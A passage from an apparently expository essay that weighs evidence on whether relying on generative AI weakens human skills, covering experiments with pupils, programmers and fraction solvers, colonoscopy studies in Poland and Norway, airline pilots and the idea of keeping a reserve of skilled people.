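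An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, attributes the loss to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. This should be the more troubling result for anyone worried about enfeeblement, because people who do not notice a loss have no reason to correct it. However, the experiment covered only one school, a few topics and one generation of chatbot, and Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it cannot show what happens after years of use.

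It also does not show that pupils lost anything they once had, because the exam covered topics they were still learning. Suppose a class scores 40 out of 100 before a course, and afterwards pupils who practised alone score 60 while pupils who used a chatbot score 50. The chatbot users gained ten points less than they would have alone, but they still know more than when they started, which is a mild case of never-skilling. Deskilling would mean finishing below 40. An experiment without a test at the beginning cannot distinguish the two, since the chatbot group ends up behind the others in either case.

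### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, extended the question from school to work. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that would write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The session lasted about an hour.

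The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme supported the work. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare gaps across different tests (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average). Articles about this experiment and the Turkish one both tend to quote a loss of 17%, but the programmers scored 17 percentage points lower, about a quarter of the control group's score, while the Turkish pupils scored 17% lower than their control group.

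The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes composing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, meaning finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI got more practice with errors. The median programmer without AI hit three errors during the tasks and had to work out what each one meant, while the median programmer with AI hit one.

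This is decent evidence about what people learn in an hour. The sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted a week. The programmers were paid a flat $150, had no job that required them to know Trio, and were told to work as fast as they could. An engineer who expected to maintain the code for two years might have read it more carefully. On the other hand, as Shen and Tamkin note, newer tools that write whole programs by themselves leave people even less to do than a chat assistant does.

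### Fractions, skipped questions and a dispute

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether AI help also makes people give up sooner. They ran three randomised experiments, of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The first two used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading-comprehension questions like those in university entrance tests. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already primed with the solution, so that typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more questions to do alone, with a button to skip any of them.

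In every experiment, the AI group got fewer of the last three questions right and skipped more. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how much of the gap in correct answers would remain if the AI group had correctly answered all the extra questions it skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group / control | Skipped, AI group / control | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
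| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 8 points |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 3 points |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 6 points |

In his Health Nerd newsletter, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz (2026) answers the question in his title, *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?*, with "Probably not". His objection to the first experiment is the most damaging. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed to solve at least three of the twelve practice problems, but the AI group could solve those by asking the AI in the sidebar. The rule removed about a quarter of the control group and 3% of the AI group, so the experiment compared controls who could do fractions with AI users who might not be able to. Meyerowitz-Katz calls it useless. Liu and colleagues concede the flaw in milder words and designed the second experiment to avoid it, with a short test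 before anyone had AI. Each group then lost about 12% of its members, and the effect shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations.

Meyerowitz-Katz also argues that the remaining differences come almost entirely from skipping, but extra skips can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, as the table shows. The three points left over in the second experiment, which has the best design, would be too few to distinguish from chance, as would the six points left over in the third, which is the smallest.

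Finally, he thinks people doing a survey for about three dollars may click "skip" out of annoyance when a convenience disappears, and that a group deprived of calculators would do the same. The controls may also have had ChatGPT open in another window all along. This suspicion is reasonable, because 35% and 25% of the people told not to use AI in two pilot studies used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin, who ran those pilots, solved the problem only by changing platforms and recording participants' screens. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on asking people not to use AI. But not all of their controls can have used it, because the group solved only 77% of some fairly simple fraction problems, and people copying from a chatbot would have solved more.

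One of the three test questions in both fraction experiments had already appeared during practice, so people who had worked it out themselves were partly remembering it. In the second experiment, people who had asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on their own opening test. This does not show that they became worse at fractions within fifteen minutes, because the opening questions were all one-step problems and most of the final ones were not. Comparing them with the control group, whose scores barely changed, does show that they fell behind other people.

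The remaining evidence suggests a small, apparently real drop in how well people perform immediately after losing the AI tool. Some of the drop reflects less willingness to try, but the experiments cannot show how much.

### Asking for answers and asking for help

Among people with access to AI, unaided performance varied widely with how they had used it. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test questions. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost exactly the control group's score. The gap was larger among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Twelve of them delegated the coding or the debugging and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, and averaged about 69%, slightly above the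 programmers who had no AI.

These habits were not randomly assigned, so the results could reflect weaker or less interested people being more likely to ask for answers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the opening test, but it had only three easy questions and could easily have missed one. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment that tested people without AI before and after practice. People requested help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once they no longer had it.

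Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, avoided the problem by keeping the AI the same and randomising a nudge. Their 704 participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave whole answers only when explicitly asked. Between exercises, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had requested so far and what that implied about their own skill. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If 70% of answers would otherwise have been right, the message would raise that to about 78%. A second intervention, which awarded more points for using less help, had no detectable effect on either requests for complete answers or unaided test performance.

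Because the message was shown to people at random, this is better evidence that copying whole answers weakens unaided performance than the comparison of self-selected groups. The message may also have made people try harder on the test, however. The result complicates both sides of the enfeeblement argument. A loss that a line of text can reduce does not look like an inevitable result of delegation. Yet without the message people mostly took the answers, and nothing obliges the maker of a popular chatbot to show them one.

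### Essays, brain recordings and questionnaires

The study that did most to spread the idea that using AI harms thinking is also among the weakest. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint about 54 people who wrote essays while wearing electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record electrical activity at the scalp. One group of 18 used a chatbot, another used a search engine and the third used neither. The first three sessions lasted twenty minutes each and were spread over four months, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). In a fourth session, 18 volunteers switched, so that chatbot users wrote unaided and unaided writers used the chatbot.

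Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the chatbot group had the weakest connectivity (statistical coupling between signals at different points on the scalp), and that effects lingered when its members later wrote alone. They called this result "cognitive debt". Margondai and colleagues report that in the first session, 83% of chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

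Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) identify several problems with the preprint in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that a study with this design needs about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as the study had. Kosmyna and colleagues apparently ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them or how they corrected for the added risk of false positives. Two passages in the preprint contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. A "significant connection" in the preprint's analysis means a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them does not necessarily have a less active brain. In one frequency band, the chatbot users had more such connections than the people writing unaided.

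The quotation test has a simpler problem. People have less reason to remember sentences they did not compose, just as a manager may be unable to quote a letter drafted by an assistant, so the results reflect who did the writing rather than a loss of ability. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group quoted as well as the group that used no tools, which does not fit the idea that any delegation creates a cognitive debt. Only the fourth session tested whether people became worse at writing alone. It cannot settle the question because it had only 18 volunteers, split between those switching from AI to unaided writing and those switching the other way, and some of them were given topics they had already written on.

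Two other widely cited papers from 2025 did not test unaided performance experimentally. As Margondai and colleagues summarise them, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 uses of generative AI and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This may be partly because people trust the tool on easy jobs, which need less thought. Gerlich studied 666 people and found that heavy users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link, which was strongest among the youngest participants. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this one of the first large demonstrations of the connection. But Gerlich collected the data at one time, so the link may exist because people who dislike effortful thinking are keener on chatbots. Both papers'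 results are compatible with AI weakening judgement, but also with it having no such effect.

### When AI help leaves people better off

The main evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from customer support. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 support agents at one firm whose new AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept part of their improvement. They also seemed to have picked up the habits of better colleagues.

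The outages were not a randomised test, and the skill is narrow, but this result is the opposite of the Turkish one. Tsipursky suggests this is because an agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and then handles the next call, whereas a pupil who copies a solution gets no such feedback. No experiment has tested the two mechanisms against each other, so this remains a guess, though it fits the difference in results between asking for answers and asking for help.

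Teaching experiments also give mixed results. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people working on algebra or statistics problems hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found generative AI raised productivity during use but had no significant effect on learning.

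Maier and colleagues also review studies with more favourable results. In one, AI tutors instructed to follow good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class. In another, access to an AI assistant made no difference on average, but people who had it generate solutions understood less, and people who asked it for explanations understood more.

Some users can therefore gain and others lose even when the average effect is zero, but this association cannot show that the way they used the assistant caused the difference. Together with the customer-support study, these results show that AI help does not always weaken learners.

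### Whether short studies would miss a slow harm

Proponents of the enfeeblement argument respond to the small and mixed results by saying that the harm they fear takes years. Liu and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water, because each act of delegation seems harmless. They propose that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working something out alone feels slower and harder, so they delegate more, which shifts their expectations again. They also suggest that people who rarely struggle with a problem never discover what they can manage, so they give up earlier. Liu and colleagues warn that if this process continues for years, its effects "may be profound and difficult to reverse".

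They are right that a short study could miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy use of AI costs a person 0.002 standard deviations of some skill every week. Over a fifteen-week term that comes to 0.03. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual threshold, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group, which here is about 17,800. After ten years at the same rate, the loss would be 1.04 standard deviations. The average user would then be level with the 15th percentile of non-users, and fifteen people in each group would be enough to detect it. A harm can therefore be invisible in every trial conducted so far and obvious a decade later.

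But an explanation of why nobody has seen a harm is not evidence that it exists, and anyone who dismisses a reassuring study as too short has to say the same about an alarming fifteen-minute one. The effects in the short experiments also can't be an early stage of the slow harm. Liu and colleagues' smallest effect was 0.20 standard deviations after a quarter of an hour. If each session's loss lasted and added to the one before, users would be a full standard deviation behind after five sessions, and teachers would almost certainly have noticed without an experiment. Most of the effect must either fade or stop growing. The experiments cannot show which, because everybody took the test as soon as the tool was removed.

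There is little evidence on how the effects of AI help change over time. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between longer and shorter interventions, which is mildly reassuring to the extent that the outcomes were measured without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues, who model how a decline might unfold, still describe irreversible decline caused by AI as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

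*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarizes the most worrying long-run evidence, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily do. They also did lastingly worse on later supervised memory questions, which they could not hand to a chatbot. The analysis is observational, though, and the period after ChatGPT's release also followed the pandemic. The pandemic is a less likely explanation for a drop concentrated in problems AI can do than for a general one, but that pattern doesn't prove AI was the cause.

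Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, similarly used competitive programming. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site with no enforced limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds letting through people who practise alongside AI and stopping those who have it do the work for them. If so, the same tool builds skill in some users and replaces it in others, and their AI-assisted work alone would not show which. However, these are exceptionally motivated young programmers, and the contests provide little evidence about people who never tried to enter.

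*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage logs cover millions of people, but they record what people produce, not what they could do alone. A fair test would have to combine the two. It would measure people's unaided skill before they start using the tool, to distinguish losing a skill from never gaining it, and test them again under supervision weeks and years after the tool is gone. The test questions would have to differ from the practice ones, and researchers would have to publish in advance a forecast of the result that would count against the worry that AI help weakens skill.

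The skill a study tests matters as much as the study's length. Fractions and the use of an unfamiliar code library are easy to mark, but the enfeeblement argument is about judgement, including the ability to notice when a machine is wrong. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which those using AI were 19% less likely to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities. That experiment measured misplaced trust on one occasion, while people were still using the tool. A long study could give people plausible wrong answers at intervals over several years and record whether they get worse at catching them.

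The hardest requirement is a comparison group. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and programmers in the pilots readily broke a promise to avoid it for one hour. Researchers will not be able to keep thousands of teenagers away from it until they are thirty. They could instead leave access alone and vary how much unaided practice people do. For example, they could ask randomly chosen schools to keep several hours of supervised AI-free work a week, which schools can enforce, and follow pupils from all the schools into adulthood. If pupils in the other schools fell steadily further behind on unaided tests, the slow harm would be real. If the gap stayed small for a decade, people who argue for the slow harm could no longer say that the studies had been too short.

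## Skill loss among experienced workers, and the step to whole societies

The classroom and laboratory experiments mostly tested people who were still learning. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that it remains unclear whether AI help also wears down skills people built years ago. A society has decades to notice that its newcomers are falling behind if experienced workers keep their abilities, but much less time if they don't. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who look for early signs of bowel cancer and from airline pilots.

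### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the video during the examination.

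Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool in late 2021. Because of a separate trial, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the tool. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

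Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less motivated and less focused when deciding alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during an examination when the AI was on.

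The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so other changes at the four centres that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill, rather than change a habit, in three months.

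Withdrawal times would help to settle this. They record how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and a hurried doctor misses more. Budzyń and colleagues had no such records. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, considers this omission important in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Zhou is also concerned that the patients differed between the two periods. Patients in the second period were younger (a median of 59 against 62), and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. The second group also included more men, which should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided ages only into under and over 60, and Zhou expects that some distortion remains.

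The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the nineteen doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the five women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. With so few doctors, one person's unusually good results in the first period can shift the total. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because the centres with the best initial rates fell furthest.

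Margondai and colleagues, whose review covers the dispute, add that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. This objection is only partly right. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). So if the doctors did get worse, they were probably missing the less dangerous growths.

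On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% on the other days and 28.4% before they had the tool. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant. If the doctors lost skill, the loss cancelled out the tool's help. If the patients or the workload changed, that could have lowered both later figures without any loss of skill.

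Other evidence suggests that such tools usually do help. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices and 97 others served as controls. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the controls. The study did not test how the doctors performed without the devices, and an accompanying editorial warned that trainees could use them as a crutch that hides a lack of skill until the devices are removed.

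Some doctors accept that the Polish figures show a change but do not see it as damage. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who can rely on the tool to spot growths spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the automation is missing, degraded or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters, describing their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asking for better trials.

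### What happened after doctors gave up the AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial of that kind at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and six had done more. Pedersen and colleagues measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

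| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and they were no worse after they stopped using it than at the start. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding a growth in the last phase were 1.03 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Six of the thirteen doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, roughly as expected by chance.

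The trial is reassuring, with some reservations. For the experienced doctors, the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so Pedersen and colleagues cannot exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the tool, possibly because they disliked it or mostly ignored it, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors had on average almost two years of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. The doctors also estimated the size of each growth themselves.

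The two studies measured different things, which may be why they disagree. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was stronger because the doctors were still using AI, and that it may disappear once they stop. That would fit Osmani's guess about habits. A driver used to a reversing camera may look over his shoulder less often without having forgotten how.

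Other evidence tends to agree with the Norwegian trial. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half the examination rooms of one centre and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, though three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Okumura and colleagues urge caution in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), writing that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method for definite conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

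The colonoscopy research makes it plausible that experienced doctors look less carefully on their own while they are getting used to an AI that does the looking for them, but it gives almost no support to the claim that they permanently lose the ability.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have delegated work to machines for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying time. A copilot carried out their instructions but was told not to point out mistakes.

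The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, yet in the simulator they generally held course, speed and altitude well. During an aborted landing, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 6% of occasions with all the aids off, compared with 38% when they steered by hand but left some automation on. Casner and colleagues still saw signs of some decay in hand-flying and thought it might merit more practice.

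Casner and colleagues found more frequent and more significant problems in the mental tasks than in the hand-flying. Without the computer that normally works out the route, pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those five misses averaged 4,686 feet. None of the pilots had recently practised navigating that way. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced errors in the heading, altitude and airspeed readings, to see whether pilots would notice and cross-check. The pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time with everything off, and how often a pilot's mind wandered during automated flight was linked to performance on the mental tasks.

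The simulator study had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft, so the results show weak skills but not how strong those skills used to be. The case for decay also rests on an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. In a 1971 paper, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

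In aviation, the abilities that fade first seem to be judgement and noticing that a machine is wrong, which matter most to the enfeeblement argument. This pattern counts against the hope that skills in general are durable. It does not show that flying became more dangerous. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, credits automation with a substantial overall improvement in flight safety, even though continuous use of it may weaken pilots' manual handling.

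Aviation had rules about lack of practice long before concerns about AI. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who has not flown for six months may no longer fly on instruments alone. But this rule doesn't cover airline pilots who fly several times a week with the autopilot on. To address this gap, the FAA, the US regulator, asked airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives further guidance on manual flying and on monitoring automated systems.

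EASA is more hesitant. It encourages airlines to consider more manual practice but does not require it, and wants them to assess carefully when pilots may practise on passenger flights. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude. So a profession with strict licensing, simulators and a strong incentive to avoid crashes noticed the problem and responded, but mostly with advice.

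### From a profession to a society

Even a proven loss among doctors or pilots would be a problem for medicine or aviation. For the third step of the enfeeblement argument to go through, in which the loss spreads to the skills that a society needs to run itself, four things have to be true of the same skill:

1. **The skill is essential.** Society would suffer badly if nobody could do the task without the machine.
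2. **Most holders lose it together.** The decline happens across the country in the same period, so that no region or generation can cover for another.
3. **No reserve remains.** Too few people keep practising to take over when the machine fails.
4. **Institutions do not react.** Regulators, employers and schools either fail to notice or fail to act in time.

Finding one's way without a phone does not count as essential. Colonoscopy is important, but the Polish doctors did not collectively lose the skill in the relevant sense, since even at a detection rate of 22.4% they still found most of what they had found before. Pilots come closest to meeting the first two conditions, but regulators reacted.

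The four conditions are not independent. The competitive pressure that makes a firm stop its staff practising also makes it cut the few specialists it was keeping in reserve, and gives it a reason to lobby against rules that would make it pay for them. If each condition were as likely as not and they were independent, all four would hold for a given skill about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Because they are linked, the chance is higher, but nobody has good data on how much higher.

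Even a small reserve of people who keep the skill can change the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country runs its electricity grid from 500 control rooms with 20 engineers in each. Software does the work, and almost all of the 10,000 engineers forget how to restart the grid by hand after a blackout. One engineer per room who still knows how, or 500 in total, is enough to restart it.

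If nobody has kept the skill, a software failure in a single room leaves that area without power until somebody repairs the software. Now suppose that 5% of the engineers, 500 people, still know how. A failure in ten rooms needs ten of them, and the grid company can send them. A failure in all 500 rooms at once needs every one of them, and the result depends on where they work. If the company has posted one to each room, the lights come back on everywhere. If the 500 are scattered at random, the chance that a particular room has none is

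0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 180 rooms have nobody who can restart them. The average engineer is almost equally unskilled in every version of the story, and yet the outcome ranges from a brief interruption to a national emergency.

A reserve costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a firm facing cheaper rivals may drop it unless a regulator makes all of them keep one. If the 500 are people who learned the job before the software arrived, and their ages are spread evenly over a thirty-year career, half will have retired after fifteen years and all of them after thirty, so somebody has to keep training newcomers without the tool. The reserve is also useful only if somebody calls it in, and control room staff who trust a wrong reading will not do so. In the simulator, the warning system was silent, and the pilots had to work out for themselves that their instruments were wrong.

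The reserve also works only for technical skills. A country can leave restarting the grid to 500 specialists, but if it left political judgement to 5% of its citizens, it would no longer govern itself in the ordinary sense. If most voters could no longer tell a good argument from a bad one without asking a machine, the few who still could would be either ignored or in charge. This is a matter of degree, since democracies already leave much judgement to officials and representatives. Still, self-government is the part of the enfeeblement argument that a reserve protects least, and the part furthest from anything researchers have measured in doctors or pilots.

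### Looking for a decline in whole populations

If AI were weakening the abilities of whole societies, large surveys should eventually show it. Some scores have fallen, but generative AI cannot have caused these declines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults in 2022 and 2023 and found that literacy had fallen or stood still in most participating countries over about a decade. Nearly all of that decade had passed when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. In the OECD's PISA tests, the mathematics scores of fifteen-year-olds fell sharply between 2018 and 2022, but students also took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had closed schools between the two rounds.

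If literacy was already falling before chatbots existed, a further fall in later surveys is not in itself a sign that chatbots are to blame. Researchers would also need evidence of AI's involvement, such as a steeper drop in places or age groups that adopted it earlier, or a drop concentrated in tasks that AI does well. The analysis of ten years of tutoring data looked for this kind of evidence, but only among the users of one program.

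The effect may also be too small for surveys to pick up yet. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI. Suppose that each of those workers had lost 0.2 standard deviations of some skill, the same size as the drop in the better-designed fraction experiment, and that the loss had lasted. The average for all workers would then have fallen by

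0.21 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

and, by the rule of thumb used earlier for sample sizes, researchers would need to test about 9,100 people before and the same number after to have a good chance of detecting it. The surveys' silence about AI is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The pooled data on older adults cannot fill the gap, because those people had formed their skills before they had the technology.

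Proponents of the enfeeblement argument reply that waiting for population data means acting late. By the time a national survey shows a clear decline, people may have spent ten or twenty years delegating tasks to AI, and a generation may have left school without practising the skills involved. This is why Critch and Krueger wanted societies to monitor abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span before any harm was visible. Sceptics answer that there is no evidence yet for a harm nobody can detect, and that the same reasoning would justify alarm about any new habit whose effects are supposed to be slow.

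The sceptics are right that the data do not show that AI is already enfeebling humanity. Apart from a disputed decline among nineteen doctors and some rusty navigation skills among sixteen pilots, nobody has shown that experienced people lose important abilities by delegating, and nobody has shown that a whole society does. The proponents are also right that it sometimes makes sense to act before anyone has shown a decline. Monitoring is cheap, does not presuppose that a decline is happening, and could count against the proponents' case by finding none.

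Their proposed monitoring would only partly measure the right thing, however. The grid example shows that a national average can be almost the same whether a country has a working reserve or none. It would be more useful to count how many people in each essential occupation can still do the job unaided, and to record where they are. The possible loss of skill among Polish doctors came to light only because they already counted the adenomas they found, and few other professions keep such a count. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

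Doctors who practise colonoscopy without AI will miss some adenomas they would have found with it, and the number can be roughly estimated. In the American veterans' hospitals, AI raised detection by 4.2 percentage points, so switching it off one day in ten would lower detection by about 0.42 points on average, missing adenomas in about 4 of every 1,000 patients. If this practice entirely prevented a 6-point loss like the Polish one on days when the AI is unavailable, it would break even with the AI unavailable about 7% of the time (0.42 / 6), or roughly 25 days a year. A hospital whose system fails less often would, by this measure alone, do better for its patients by leaving the AI on and having doctors practise in a simulator. The calculation comes out differently for a skill that people need once in twenty years, when the stakes are very high.

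## Whether lost abilities could be recovered

If AI weakened skills that a society cannot do without, the harm would be serious, but critics see no reason to accept the fourth step of the enfeeblement argument, that nobody could reverse the decline. Lapsed pianists take lessons again, children learn things their parents never knew, and the books are still available. A society that had let its abilities decline would eventually notice, and would then have a strong motive to practise. The critics' objection holds if even one of these ways of recovering lost abilities remains open.

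### How quickly a lapsed skill returns

Skills fade fast without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and in speed after about 13 months. Purely mental skills may fade sooner. Econlib (2016), an economics website, quotes a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues that found less decay in physical tasks than in cognitive ones. That fits the airline pilots, who steered better than they navigated.

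But relearning usually takes less time than learning did. Psychologists call the difference savings. *Visuomotor adaptation across the lifespan* reports savings in every age group when people steered a rotated cursor a second time, though an earlier study of children aged 10 to 12 found none.

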